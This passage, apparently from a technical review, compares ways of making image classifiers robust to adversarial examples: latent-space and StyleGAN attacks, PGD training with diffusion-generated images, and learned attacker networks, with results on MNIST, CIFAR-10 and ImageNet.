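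| PGD-trained network | Clean accuracy | PGD success rate | Latent search | Latent search with added noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.4% | 10.4% | 85.2% | 85.0% |
| SVHN | 96.3% | 59.9% | 84.2% | 91.6% |
| CelebA | 97.3% | 20.5% | 91.1% | 86.7% |

The attack's reported success rate was 88.8% against the MNIST classifier with a mathematical guarantee and 86.6% against a second classifier with a weaker guarantee. The digit 1 was the hardest to attack in both cases, with success rates of 57.3% and 48.3%.

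Song and colleagues cautioned that the PGD and latent-search figures are not directly comparable. PGD had the advantage that any wrong label counted as a success, while their latent-search attacks had to produce a particular one. But PGD also had to stay close to a test image, which was a large disadvantage. When they raised the PGD budget to 0.31 against the weaker of the two guaranteed classifiers, PGD's success rate reached 86.0%, though the images looked much more obviously altered.

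The two columns also measure different things. A PGD attempt starts from a given test image and can fail. Latent search keeps drawing new codes until it has fooled the classifier, so its success rate leaves out the failed searches. The 85.2% on MNIST therefore means that an attacker who can try many codes will obtain misclassified images, most of which will still show the right digit. It doesn't mean that the network would misread 85.2% of new digits under attack. With 100 images for each pair of true and target labels, the MNIST and SVHN figures are each based on about 9,000 images, but the CelebA figure is based on 200.

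Wang and colleagues, who developed AT-GAN, obtained similar results when they ran the same latent search against their own PGD-trained networks. On CelebA, the search succeeded 81.6% to 90.6% of the time, compared with about 11% for PGD. On three of four MNIST architectures, it succeeded 80.7% to 87.8% of the time, compared with 5.9% to 36.2% for PGD. On the fourth, PGD succeeded more often than latent search, 81.1% to 44.5%, but PGD training had evidently done little to protect that network.

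Dunn, Pouget and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Generation of Unrestricted Adversarial Inputs*, fine-tuned the generator to fool a particular classifier instead of searching for latent codes. After human checks, their untargeted attack succeeded 80% of the time against an MNIST classifier with guaranteed robustness to small perturbations, and 90% of the time against an ordinary one. Robustness to small perturbations seems to have given the first classifier only a little protection against larger changes.

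### Weak transfer and the cost of new images

Attackers often cannot inspect the classifier they want to fool, so they make adversarial examples against another classifier and hope they transfer. Song and colleagues tested five other classifiers on the annotator-confirmed images that had fooled the PGD-trained MNIST network. A network with the same architecture, trained without PGD, still labelled 95.1% correctly. Two deeper networks of a different design, one of them PGD-trained, scored 92.7% and 93.7%. The two classifiers with guarantees did worse, at 77.1% and 84.3%. Added noise made the images transfer better, reducing the lowest accuracy to 63.0%.

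Song and colleagues called this transfer moderate, but "weak" seems fairer for the version without noise. A network of the same design classified nearly all of these sevens correctly, so the images were not inherently hard to read and the mistakes they exposed were largely particular to one trained network. In tests by Wang and colleagues, latent search transferred less well than PGD to an undefended MNIST network but better to a PGD-trained one. Between 20% and 24% of latent-search images made against one network fooled a second, whether or not the second had adversarial training. PGD examples fooled the ordinary version of the second network 97.5% of the time and the PGD-trained version 4.1% of the time.

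Because transfer is weak, few images made to fool one network would fool another. Images made for the network being trained would presumably also become less useful as its parameters changed, so the trainer needs a continuing supply of new ones. Wang and colleagues found that latent search took at least 2.5 minutes to make 1,000 MNIST images, while PGD took 1.8 seconds. At those speeds, making one adversarial image for each of the 60,000 MNIST training images would take at least two and a half hours with latent search and less than two minutes with PGD. Learned attackers don't need to search once they have been trained. AT-GAN took 0.2 seconds per 1,000 images, and Dunn and colleagues reported that their method was 400 to 2,000 times faster than latent search.

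*AdvDiff* (2023) attributes some of the shortcomings of earlier attacks to unstable GAN training and instead uses a diffusion model to generate unrestricted adversarial examples.

### How StyleGAN training works

In *Fine-Grained Synthesis of Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, an early version of their work, Poursaeed, Jiang and colleagues (2019) objected that latent search gives the attacker little control. A small change to an AC-GAN code can alter the whole picture or make it unrealistic. They chose StyleGAN because it separates an image's coarse features from its fine ones.

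StyleGAN passes the latent code through a small network, then converts the result into style variables, s, for each layer of the generator. These control features such as viewpoint, furniture and colour in a picture of a bedroom. Each layer also receives random noise variables, η, which determine small details. The image is g(s, η).

Poursaeed and colleagues change s and η with signed gradient steps much like those of PGD. Let t be the label to which the classifier gives the lowest probability for the starting image. For a bedroom, t might be "church". Each step lowers the classifier's loss for this wrong label:

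s ← s − α · sign(∇ₛ L(θ, g(s, η), t))

η ← η − β · sign(∇_η L(θ, g(s, η), t))

Moving towards the least likely label worked better in the experiments than raising the loss for the correct one. The step size α was 0.004 for the style variables. For the noise variables, β was 0.2 on LSUN, a large set of photographs of scenes and objects, and 0.1 on CelebA-HQ, a set of high-resolution faces.

One round of training then proceeds as follows:

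1. Draw random inputs and generate an ordinary image, with its style and noise variables.
2. Select a group of neighbouring layers, such as layers 1–2 or 3–4, and leave the variables of the other layers unchanged.
3. Take signed steps on the selected variables until the classifier mislabels the image.
4. Discard the image if ten steps are not enough.
5. Train the classifier on equal numbers of clean and adversarial images, and make new adversarial images as it changes.

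The layer groups give the classifier different kinds of mistake to learn from. In an 18-layer generator, changes to the first six layers can alter an object's pose or add and remove objects, while changes to the last six mainly affect colour and fine detail. If the search changed all the layers at once, the coarse changes would usually dominate.

Poursaeed and colleagues capped the number of steps at ten to keep unrealistic images out of the training set. They had found that noise changes needed 3.7 to 6.2 steps on average to fool a classifier, and style changes needed 6.8 to 9.1. The number varied considerably between images, so the cap probably excludes many style-based examples.

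The cap also limits how far the search can go. A signed step changes each selected style variable by at most 0.004, so ten steps can change it by at most 0.04. On LSUN, the corresponding limit for a noise variable is 2.0. Although the method places no bound on the change in pixels, every adversarial image comes from a small box around the starting variables. The training problem is therefore close to that of Mądry and colleagues, with the search moved from the pixels of a real image to the internal variables of a generated one:

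min_θ E[ max L(θ, g(s′, η′), y) ], with s′ and η′ close to random starting values s and η

This description is approximate, because the actual search targets one wrong label and stops as soon as the classifier makes a mistake. In addition, PGD training originally used only adversarial examples, whereas half of the images here are clean.

### From the failure to the remedy

In experiments so far, PGD-trained classifiers mislabel many generated images that people can recognise. Poursaeed and colleagues found the same weakness in a classifier that uses randomised smoothing, a method with guaranteed robustness to small ℓ2 changes. Its accuracy was 63.1% on clean images, 37.8% on images with altered noise variables and 21.7% on images with altered style variables. These results do not show whether training on such images will remove the weakness. That depends on how accurate the retrained classifier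 is under new attacks.

Song and colleagues attributed both perturbation attacks and their own attack to covariate shift, in which test inputs come from a different distribution from the training inputs. They called for training methods that generalise across distributions, or for better ways to detect a shift. Training on generated adversarial images could be one such training method if the classifier learned something that applied beyond those images.

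Poursaeed and colleagues provided some direct evidence by training classifiers on images from the latent search of Song and colleagues. Accuracy on such images rose from 12.8% to 84.5% on MNIST, from 14.9% to 86.4% on SVHN and from 16.2% to 85.9% on CelebA, while clean accuracy fell slightly. These gains are large, but they were measured against the attack used in training. One-step training had also succeeded against its own attack but failed completely against PGD.

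Gilmer and colleagues explained that if the attacker first commits to a procedure that ignores the defender's model, the procedure's outputs follow a fixed distribution, so the defender can collect samples and train on them. If the procedure depends on the model, retraining changes the distribution. Latent search and StyleGAN training both use the classifier's gradients, so a fair test requires running the search again on the retrained classifier.

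Dunn and colleagues ran a test of this kind on MNIST. In each round they fine-tuned a generator to fool the current classifier, added 80,000 of its images to the training set, and continued training until the classifier got almost everything right. Then they fine-tuned the original generator again. After 30 rounds the classifier had learned to handle the earlier attacks, but the new generator could still fool it with more than 80% of its images.

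This result is the strongest evidence against the remedy from these early experiments, but it is not conclusive. The 80% includes any images that fooled the classifier but no longer showed the intended digit. The classifier also trained on a large fixed batch between attacks, whereas PGD training makes new examples at every update. More frequent attacks might have worked better, just as PGD training succeeded where one-step training had failed.

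To make a convincing case for the remedy, researchers would need to run a new search against the finished classifier, allow more than ten steps, and have people check the labels. They would also need to try attacks that use a different generator or none, because a real attacker doesn't have to use the defender's StyleGAN. Poursaeed and colleagues did test several kinds of attack that their training had not included, and reported gains. Some of the benefit might come from having more images. To check, researchers would have to train a second classifier on the same number of ordinary StyleGAN images, made without the adversarial steps, and attack both classifiers in the same way.

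## The case for running PGD on generated images

A generator can supply more ordinary images for PGD to perturb, instead of making attacks itself. Supporters of this method argue that PGD-trained classifiers fail on so many test images largely because the usual datasets are too small.

### Why robustness takes more data

The 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 are enough for an ordinary network to classify about 95% of the test images correctly. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) asked whether they are also enough to train a robust network. They trained a large network with PGD until it classified the training images correctly even under attack. On test images, its clean accuracy was about 87%, but its robust accuracy was only 47%.

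Schmidt and colleagues then proved that some problems need more data for robustness, whatever the training method. In their first model, an input has d features, and its class determines whether each feature averages about +1 or about −1. Random noise hides this signal in any single feature, but adding all the features together reveals it. One labelled example is enough to train a linear classifier with at most 1% error. To keep the error that low when an attacker can change every feature by ε, the classifier needs a number of examples proportional to ε²√d. With fewer than about ε²√d/log d, no learning method does much better than guessing. The number of examples needed therefore grows with image size, roughly doubling from an MNIST digit with 784 values to a CIFAR-10 photograph with 3,072.

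The reason is that small changes to many features add up, as Goodfellow and colleagues described. Suppose there are 10,000 features and the noise has a standard deviation of 5. The classifier uses its one training example as its weights. For a new input of the same class, the score averages 10,000 with a standard deviation of about 2,600, so it almost never falls below zero. But the weights are mostly noise, with an average size of about 4. An attacker who shifts every feature by 0.25 against the sign of its weight lowers the score by about 10,000, and the classifier gets about half the inputs wrong. Averaging 25 training examples reduces the noise in the weights from 5 to 1. The same attack then lowers the score by only about 2,900, and the classifier is almost always right.

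How many extra examples robustness requires depends on the data. In a second model, every feature is +1 or −1. Linear classifiers again need many more examples to be robust, but a classifier that first rounds each feature to +1 or −1 needs only one example. This rounding resembles the thresholding filters that Mądry and colleagues found in their MNIST network, but no such simple step is available for photographs.

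The extra examples don't all need human labels. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* (Zhai, Cai and colleagues, 2019) splits the expected error under attack into two parts. One measures accuracy on unmodified inputs, and the other measures how stable the predictions are when inputs change slightly. Only the first depends on the correct labels.

More data may not help on every measure. In *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap*, Chen, Min and colleagues (2020) compared the errors of robust and ordinary classifiers in similar simple models. They proved that more data can widen the gap between the two errors, and worked out when, if ever, the gap starts to shrink.

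### Robust overfitting

Researchers usually train ordinary networks for as long as they can, because the test error rarely gets worse. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) found that longer PGD training can make the test error under attack worse. On CIFAR-10, their network's error on attacked test images fell to 43.2% about halfway through training, then rose to 51.4% by the end, while the training loss kept falling. They called this robust overfitting and also found it on SVHN, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. On ImageNet, the error under attack rose from 62.7% to 85.5%.

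The simplest remedy is early stopping, or keeping the version of the network that did best on held-out images. With early stopping, the original method of Mądry and colleagues matched newer methods that had seemed better. Rice and colleagues also tried penalizing large weights, altering the training images in several ways, and training on additional unlabelled images. Of these, only the additional images sometimes gave a more robust network than early stopping, though the results fluctuated from one pass over the data to the next.

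### The TRADES loss

Most of the experiments with generated images replace the loss of Mądry and colleagues with TRADES, which *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019) introduced. For an image x with label y, it is

L(θ, x, y) + β · max_{x′ ∈ S(x)} KL( p(x′) ‖ p(x) )

p(x) is the network's list of class probabilities for x. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, measures how much two such lists differ, and is zero when they are the same. The first term rewards a correct answer on the clean image. The second penalises any change in the probabilities within the norm ball, with weight β. PGD now searches for the point where the probabilities change most.

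Suppose that in a two-class problem, the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.9 on the clean image and 0.6 on the attacked one. The first term is −ln 0.9, or about 0.11. The divergence is 0.6 · ln(0.6/0.9) + 0.4 · ln(0.4/0.1), or about 0.31. With β = 5, the total is about 1.66, and nearly all of it comes from the change in the probabilities, even though the network still classifies the attacked image correctly.

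The second term does not contain the label y, so it can use images with uncertain labels. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) applies the loss to unlabelled images after labelling them with an ordinary classifier.

### The recipe

Diffusion-augmented PGD training, which papers call DM-AT or DMAT, works as follows:

1. Train a diffusion model on the classifier's own training images and no others.
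2. Sample a large set of new images, usually a million or more, and store them.
3. Give each image a label. Gowal and colleagues used the answer of an ordinary classifier with 95.68% clean accuracy. Wang, Pang and colleagues used a class-conditional model, which receives the label before it makes the image.
4. Fill each training batch with fixed shares of real and generated images.
5. Run PGD on every image in the batch, usually for ten steps, and update the classifier to lower the TRADES loss.

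If α is the share of real images, the objective is

min_θ α · E_real[ max L(θ, x′, y) ] + (1 − α) · E_generated[ max L(θ, x′, y) ]

with TRADES usually taking the place of the plain worst-case loss. Setting α to 1 gives back ordinary PGD training.

Adding generated images does not make an epoch longer, so each one is repeated less often as the generated set grows. In the longest CIFAR-10 run by Wang and colleagues, with 20 million generated images and 2,400 epochs, the classifier trains on each real image about 480 times and each generated image about five times. After training, the classifier runs without the diffusion model.

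Gowal and colleagues argued that for a generative model to add anything to the 50,000 images it was trained on, its images must be varied and must not simply repeat the originals. They checked this by finding each new image's nearest neighbour, measured by the features of a trained network, among equal numbers of training images, test images and other new images. Mixup, which blends pairs of training images, produced images whose nearest neighbour was a training image 90% of the time. For images from a diffusion model, the nearest neighbour was a training image 29.3% of the time and a test image 29.2% of the time. The diffusion model was not trained on the test images, so it was doing more than copying its training set.

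### GANs and diffusion models as sources

Gowal and colleagues made a million images with each of five methods and trained the same kind of network on each set, mixed with real images. Trained without generated images, the network had a robust accuracy of 54.44% on CIFAR-10 under a combination of attacks about as strong as AutoAttack. Fréchet Inception distance (FID), the usual measure of image quality, compares the overall statistics of generated and real images, and lower is better.

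| Source of generated images | FID | Nearest neighbour is another generated image | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian fitted to each class | 117.62 | 99.7% | 55.37% |
| VDVAE (variational autoencoder) | 26.44 | 75.9% | 55.51% |
| BigGAN | 13.78 | 70.2% | 55.99% |
| StyleGAN2 | 2.57 | 44.7% | 58.17% |
| DDPM (diffusion model) | 3.15 | 41.5% | 60.73% |

The Gaussian images are coloured blurs, yet they helped slightly. StyleGAN2 had the best FID, but the diffusion model, whose images were spread more evenly among the real ones, gave the more robust classifier. Without any real images, the classifier reached 58.43% with diffusion images, more than with the real training set alone, but only 43.34% with BigGAN images. The BigGAN classifier scored more than 50 points higher on new BigGAN images than on real ones, so it had learned to be robust on a narrower set of images.

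Sehwag, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Learning Meets Generative Models*, found a larger difference between the two kinds of generator. Their network's robust accuracy was 53.1% without generated images, 52.5% with StyleGAN images and 60.6% with diffusion images. The two groups disagree about whether StyleGAN images help, possibly because Gowal and colleagues chose the best share of real images separately for each generator, and the best share varied. On CelebA the gap between the GAN and the diffusion model was only 0.3 points.

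Sehwag and colleagues also looked for a better guide than FID. They defined a classifier's average robustness as the mean distance from an input to the nearest point it misclassifies. They proved that this average can differ between real and generated images by no more than the conditional Wasserstein distance, which is roughly how far the generated images of each class would have to move to match the real ones. This distance is hard to compute, so they devised a substitute called ARC. They trained a discriminator to tell real from generated images while an attacker perturbed both, and measured how quickly the discriminator failed as the attack budget grew. If small perturbations make the two sets indistinguishable, the sets must be close together.

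To test ARC, they trained a small network only on images from each of seven generators. The diffusion model's images gave a robust accuracy of 53.1%, compared with 48.7% for the 50,000 real images, while the six GANs gave between 32.4% and 45.0%. ARC ranked all seven generators in order of robust accuracy. FID ranked StyleGAN above the diffusion model and put the third most useful generator last. An ordinary discriminator was not useful for ranking them, because even a four-layer network distinguished every generator's images from real ones almost perfectly.

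These comparisons date from 2021 and concern the GANs of that time. The later work on CIFAR-10 described below mostly used diffusion models.

### More images and better images

Gowal and colleagues used 100 million diffusion-generated images and a large network to raise robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 66.10%, from a previous best without outside data of 57.14%. Gains like this often come from combining more images with larger networks and longer training. To isolate the effect of more images, Wang and colleagues trained one architecture for 400 epochs with different numbers of generated images.

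| Generated images | Best clean accuracy | AutoAttack, best version | AutoAttack, end of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.55% | 54.37% | 45.29% |
| 100,000 | 88.20% | 58.85% | 53.42% |
| 500,000 | 90.76% | 62.76% | 62.77% |
| 1 million | 91.13% | 63.35% | 63.50% |
| 50 million | 91.24% | 64.53% | 64.51% |

This is the clearest evidence for the method, because only the images change. Adding a million generated images raises robust accuracy by nine points and clean accuracy by nearly seven. Robust overfitting, which lowers robust accuracy by nine points without generated images, has disappeared by 500,000 images. Beyond a million, the gains are small. Wang and colleagues attributed this to the network's limited capacity, but the training was also short. In 400 epochs the classifier trains on at most 16 million generated images, so most of a set of 50 million goes unused. With 20 million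 images, extending training from 400 to 2,400 epochs raised the final robust accuracy from 63.84% to 67.30%.

Image quality mattered less once it was reasonably good. The diffusion model makes rough images if it removes the noise in only a few steps. With a million five-step images, which had an FID of 35.54, robust accuracy was 57.78%, still higher than with no generated images. Ten steps improved the FID to 2.48 and robust accuracy to 62.81%, while twenty steps gave 1.82 and 63.35%.

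The generated images also changed the effect of β. Without them, a larger β usually raises robust accuracy but lowers clean accuracy. With a million generated images, raising β from 2 to 5 still increased robust accuracy, from 62.32% to 63.35%, but raising it to 8 lowered both robust and clean accuracy.

### Scaling laws and a ceiling

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, asked how far this approach could go. They trained many networks of different sizes on generated sets of different size and quality, and fitted a formula to the loss on attacked test images. In slightly simplified notation, it is

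loss = A / Nᵃ + B · (1 + FID)ᵖ / Dᵇ + E · (1 + FID)^q

N is the number of parameters in the network and D is the number of training images. The other letters are constants fitted to the results. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow, but the last does not, so it sets a minimum loss that only better images can lower. The formula also predicted the losses for two generated datasets that were not used to fit it.

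According to the formula, the network and the dataset should grow at about the same rate if the images are good. Wang and colleagues' best network was therefore too large for the amount of data it was trained on. With the same amount of computation, Bartoldson and colleagues trained a network less than a third of the size on more images and reached 71.59% under AutoAttack, compared with 70.69% for the larger network. Their largest run, on 500 million samples, reached 73.71%, with a clean accuracy of 93.68%. Another network reached 71.7% with no real images in its own training set.

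The formula also predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, even with perfect generated images and unlimited computation. Getting close would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading processors of 2024. Such a long extrapolation is uncertain, and it assumes the same training method and family of networks.

To test the predicted ceiling, three members of the team and the AI model GPT-4 labelled the 2,629 attacked images that had fooled the best network. The people labelled about 64% of them correctly on average. Assuming they would have labelled all the other attacked images correctly, their accuracy on the full test set would be 90.46%, close to the ceiling. Bartoldson and colleagues judged 727 of the images invalid because the original label no longer fitted. Some showed no clear object, and others seemed to show an object of the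 wrong class. Without the invalid images, the network's robust accuracy would be 79.49%.

Three people from one laboratory are a small sample, and they also mislabelled some of the unmodified versions. Still, everyone who labelled both versions was at least 21 points less accurate on the attacked ones. The usual assumption that a change of 8/255 per pixel does not change the true label therefore seems to be false for some images when the attack has to fool a very robust network.

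### Results in 2026

Huang and colleagues give comparable figures for several versions of the method on CIFAR-10. All the networks were trained against ℓ∞ attacks with a budget of 8/255. The last column shows their accuracy under ℓ2 attacks with a budget of 0.5, which were not used in training.

| Network | Generated images | Epochs | Clean | AutoAttack, ℓ∞ | AutoAttack, ℓ2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
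| WRN-34-10 | None | 200 | 84.62% | 55.27% | 62.28% |
| WRN-28-10 | 1 million | 400 | 91.12% | 63.35% | 66.70% |
| WRN-28-10 | 20 million | 2,400 | 92.44% | 67.31% | 70.25% |
| WRN-70-16 | 50 million | 2,000 | 93.25% | 70.69% | 69.78% |
| ViT-B/2 | 50 million | 2,000 | 94.35% | 71.31% | 72.00% |
| ViT-B/2 with alignment | 50 million | 2,000 | 95.13% | 72.03% | 73.68% |

WRN networks are wide versions of a standard image network, and ViT-B/2 is a transformer. The rows differ in architecture and training length as well as data, so the 16-point rise from the first ℓ∞ figure to the fifth is not due to generated images alone. The last two rows can be compared directly. The final ℓ∞ figure is below the 73.71% that Bartoldson and colleagues reached with ten times as many samples.

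The alignment in the last row uses the diffusion model a second time. As the model removes noise from an image, it computes internal features of the image's content. Huang and colleagues add a loss term that encourages the classifier's features for an attacked image to resemble the frozen diffusion model's features for the original. A small network maps between the two sets of features. On CIFAR-10, this adds about 4% to the training time. Alignment also helps without generated images, raising the first network in the table to 89.18% clean and 57.71% robust accuracy.

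Diffusion features are not a substitute for PGD. In *Diffusion Models are Robust Pretrainers*, Yagoda, Abu-Hussein and Giryes (2025) trained small classifiers on frozen diffusion features without adversarial training and reported 46% accuracy under AutoAttack for one of them. Their method adds random noise to each input, which can mislead an attack. When Huang and colleagues tested the same classifier with an attack that accounts for the randomness, accuracy fell to 17.3%.

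Huang and colleagues also suggested that the quality of generated images, which earlier work mostly credited, might not be the main reason they help. They pointed out that generated images tend to be easier to classify than real ones. They also found that a network trained with generated images needed 11 directions in its feature space to keep 99% of its clean accuracy, compared with 14 for a network trained without them. Training on generated images may therefore lead the classifier to learn simpler features.

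This evidence is indirect, but older results also suggest that image quality is not the whole explanation. Blurred Gaussian images helped a little, and StyleGAN2 images helped less than diffusion images despite a better FID. For a single diffusion model, however, better images produced more robust classifiers. FID seems fairly useful for comparing settings of one generator but not for comparing different generators.

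The benefit on ImageNet has grown since 2021, when Gowal and colleagues gained only 0.86 points with five million generated images. With four million images from a newer diffusion model, Huang and colleagues raised the robust accuracy of one network from 49.40% to 54.34% and of another from 51.62% to 54.88%, at a budget of 4/255. Both of these networks had already learned general visual features from other data, so their results are not directly comparable with Gowal's.

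### Inputs outside the norm ball

Running PGD on a generated image adds one more norm ball to the training set, but an attacker who manufactures a stop sign or searches a latent space doesn't have to stay inside any of these balls. Nearly all the robustness figures for this method come from norm-bounded attacks, so they don't measure how well these classifiers would resist the latent search of Song and colleagues.

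Extra images might still help indirectly, since ordinary mistakes also count as unrestricted adversarial examples. Errors on unmodified test images fall from 15.38% in the first row of the 2026 table to 4.87% in the last. But an attacker doesn't pick images at random. They can try many codes and need to find only a few of the remaining mistakes.

The recipe also tends to leave out the images that such an attacker would look for. If an ordinary classifier supplies the labels, any generated image that fools it enters the training set with the wrong label. Gowal and colleagues therefore made it a condition of their theory that the generator not produce adversarial examples for the labelling classifier, and noted that random sampling rarely produces them. Wang and colleagues built their set of a million images by generating five million and keeping the fifth of each class that an ordinary classifier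 scored highest. This filter would remove most images that fool that classifier, whereas StyleGAN training searches for images that fool the classifier being trained.

Robustness carries over inconsistently even when only the norm of the attack changes. On CIFAR-10, networks that were more robust to the ℓ∞ attacks used in training were mostly more robust to ℓ2 attacks too. But the WRN-70-16 network was 3.4 points better than the smaller network above it in the table under ℓ∞ attacks and slightly worse under ℓ2 attacks. On ImageNet, adding generated images to the training data of a ViT-B/16 transformer raised its accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks by 3.3 points but lowered its accuracy under ℓ2 attacks from 53.26% to 50.75%. Huang and colleagues warn that good results on standard benchmarks may give "a false sense of security" about other threat models.

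Gowal and colleagues thought that training on images altered in a generator's latent space had the opposite limitation, improving robustness to changes in an image's content but not to small norm-bounded perturbations.

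## Can a trained generator replace PGD inside the norm ball?

A neural network can learn to produce a norm-bounded perturbation in a single pass, without PGD, and a classifier can train on the result. The threat model and the labels stay the same as in PGD training, because the altered image remains within ε of a real one. Only the search for the worst input changes, so researchers can compare the two methods under identical attacks.

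### How a learned attacker works

The attacker g takes an image x and outputs one number for each pixel value. The last layer squeezes these numbers into the allowed range:

δ = ε · tanh(g(x))

As in latent search with added noise, tanh keeps every change within ε, so the attacker needs no projection step. With ε = 8/255, an output of 1.2 before tanh raises a pixel value by about 6.7/255, and an output of 10 raises it by almost exactly 8/255.

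Baluja and Fischer (2017), in *Adversarial Transformation Networks*, trained networks to attack a fixed classifier. They set no hard limit ε on the perturbation. One term of the loss penalised the distance between the original and altered images, and another moved a chosen wrong class to the top of the classifier's ranking while keeping the other classes in order. On MNIST, a weaker distance penalty raised one design's average success rate from 66.6% to 91.4%, but the digits resembled the originals less. They suggested adding such images to training batches and replacing any attack network that stopped fooling the classifier, but they tested only the attack and did not train a defended classifier.

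*Generative Adversarial Trainer* (Lee, Han and Lee, 2017) trained a classifier and an attacker in turn. The attacker converts the gradient of each image into a perturbation, and the classifier learns to label both the original and the perturbed image correctly. The paper's main reported result was a lower generalisation error on CIFAR images, which is evidence of better performance on new images but not of resistance to PGD.

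Wang and Yu (2019), in *A Direct Approach to Robust Deep Learning Using Adversarial Networks*, wrote the contest as a single min-max problem. With ψ for the attacker's parameters, it is

min_θ max_ψ E[ L(θ, x, y) + λ · L(θ, x + δ_ψ(x), y) ]

For each batch, training does the following:

1. Compute a perturbation for every image with the current attacker.
2. Update ψ to raise the classifier's loss on the perturbed images, and repeat this several times.
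3. Update θ to lower the loss on the clean and perturbed images together.

A learned attacker keeps its parameters from one batch to the next, so it can reuse patterns that worked on earlier images, whereas PGD starts over each time.

### One network for every image

All the images share the attacker's parameters, which limits how high the attacker can push the loss:

max_ψ E[ L(θ, x + δ_ψ(x), y) ] ≤ E[ max_{x′ ∈ S(x)} L(θ, x′, y) ]

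Suppose that a pattern raises the loss on one image to 1.5 and lowers it on another to 0.1, while the opposite pattern does the reverse. Searching separately for each image gives an average loss of 1.5. An attacker that adds the same pattern to both images reaches an average of only 0.8, and a classifier trained against it may remain vulnerable to the separate searches.

A more flexible attacker can narrow this gap. *On Neural Network approximation of ideal adversarial attack* (2023) analyses attackers as approximations to the best possible attack function and treats AdvGAN, Xiao and colleagues' perturbation generator, as a special case. During training, however, the best attack changes whenever the classifier changes.

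Some attackers do learn a single pattern. One of Baluja and Fischer's ImageNet attackers, whose target class was "soccer ball", added roughly the same faint piece of a ball to every picture. To measure how much damage such simple attackers can do, Wang and Yu trained several against fixed CIFAR-10 classifiers, with ε = 8/256. One received only the class label, so it could produce ten patterns, one for each class.

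| Attack | Accuracy of ordinary classifier | Accuracy of PGD-trained classifier |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.59% | 75.30% |
| Learned, from a random vector | 45.27% | 74.13% |
| Learned, from the label | 11.17% | 70.15% |
| Learned, from the image | 6.08% | 71.26% |
| PGD, 10 steps | 1.32% | 41.16% |

Ten fixed patterns fooled the ordinary classifier on most images. Against the PGD-trained classifier, the best learned attacker lowered accuracy by only five points, while PGD lowered it by 34. The learned attackers therefore missed most of the adversarial examples that PGD found for this classifier. This is a serious weakness in training, where the classifier should become more robust over time.

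Giving the attacker gradients seems to help a lot. In *Learning to Defend by Learning to Attack*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2018) designed one attacker that receives only the image, another that also receives the gradient of the loss, and a third that repeats the gradient-based step twice. Dong, Deng and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Distributional Training for Robust Deep Learning*, cite Jiang and colleagues' finding that the image alone can give poor results. They gave their attacker two gradients, one at the clean image and one at a one-step adversarial example. When they trained a new attacker this way on a finished PGD-trained network, it reduced accuracy to 50.46%, close to the 50.03% under 20-step PGD. The networks differ from Wang and Yu's, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a learned attacker can match PGD if given the information PGD uses.

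AdvGAN is a partial exception, since its generator receives only the image. Xiao and colleagues used it to reduce the accuracy of the public MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues to 88.93%, while their own version of PGD reduced it to 93.66%. Much stronger searches give figures similar to AdvGAN's. Mądry and colleagues measured 89.3% with 20 restarts of PGD, and AutoAttack later gave 88.50%. One network can therefore find about as many adversarial examples as a thorough search when the images are simple and the target is fixed. Xiao and colleagues suggested that AdvGAN could speed up adversarial training, but they did not train a classifier on its images.

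A generator is harder to train against a classifier that keeps changing. Wang and Yu found that the classifier tended to become too strong for the generator. The generator could then seem unable to improve, even though a few more updates would have made it stronger. They therefore updated the generator five times on each batch. They also added a term to the classifier's loss that discouraged updates after which the generator could quickly raise the loss again.

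These measures only partly worked. After training, Wang and Yu fitted a new attacker to the CIFAR-10 classifier, and accuracy fell from 91.08% to 53.68%. The classifier had learned to resist the attacker it trained against much better than a new one. The review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) identifies catastrophic forgetting as another risk of training two networks against each other: a network can lose what it learned earlier in training.

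### The cost of each update

A trained generator is fast. Xiao and colleagues reported that AdvGAN made 1,000 adversarial examples in less than 0.01 seconds, compared with 0.06 seconds for the one-step gradient attack. These times exclude training the generator, which matters in adversarial training because the generator has to keep learning for as long as the classifier does.

A fairer measure is the number of forward and backward passes per update of the classifier's weights. The counts below follow from the published algorithms and exclude extras such as Wang and Yu's added loss term.

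| Method | Passes through the classifier | Passes through the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, 7 steps | 8 | 0 |
| PGD, 10 steps | 11 | 0 |
| Dong and colleagues, learned attacker | 3 | 1 |
| Wang and Yu, CIFAR-10 | at least 6 | at least 5 |
| Wang and Yu, MNIST | at least 26 | at least 25 |

In Dong and colleagues' method, two of the three classifier passes compute the gradients that the attacker receives. The third supplies the gradients for updating both networks at once. Each epoch was nearly twice as fast as with seven-step PGD. The saving is smaller than one might expect from the pass counts alone because the attacker is itself a big network, with up to 512 filters in a layer.

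Wang and Yu's method saves much less computation. On MNIST they ran five rounds of five attacker updates for each classifier update, so the classifier processed each batch more often than in the ten-step PGD training they compared it with. A learned attacker saves computation only if it needs very few updates to stay effective as the classifier changes.

### Robustness after training

Wang and Yu tested their classifiers with ten-step PGD, a fairly weak white-box test. On MNIST, PGD training gave 92.92% robust accuracy, and training against the learned attacker gave 87.09%. On CIFAR-10, the result depended on the size of the classifier. Training a small network against the learned attacker gave slightly higher robust accuracy than PGD training (44.28% versus 41.16%). PGD training did much better with a network ten times as wide, reaching 60.15% compared with 49.55% for the learned attacker.

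The small network reached only 75.30% clean accuracy after PGD training, so it was probably too small for that method. The result for the wide network is therefore more informative.

Wang and Yu emphasised a different test, which used adversarial examples transferred from another network. When they made the examples with PGD on an ordinary network, the small classifier trained against the learned attacker scored 79.48% and the PGD-trained one scored 74.23%. But the first classifier had a much higher clean accuracy, and the attack lowered its accuracy by nearly 12 points, compared with about one point for the PGD-trained classifier.

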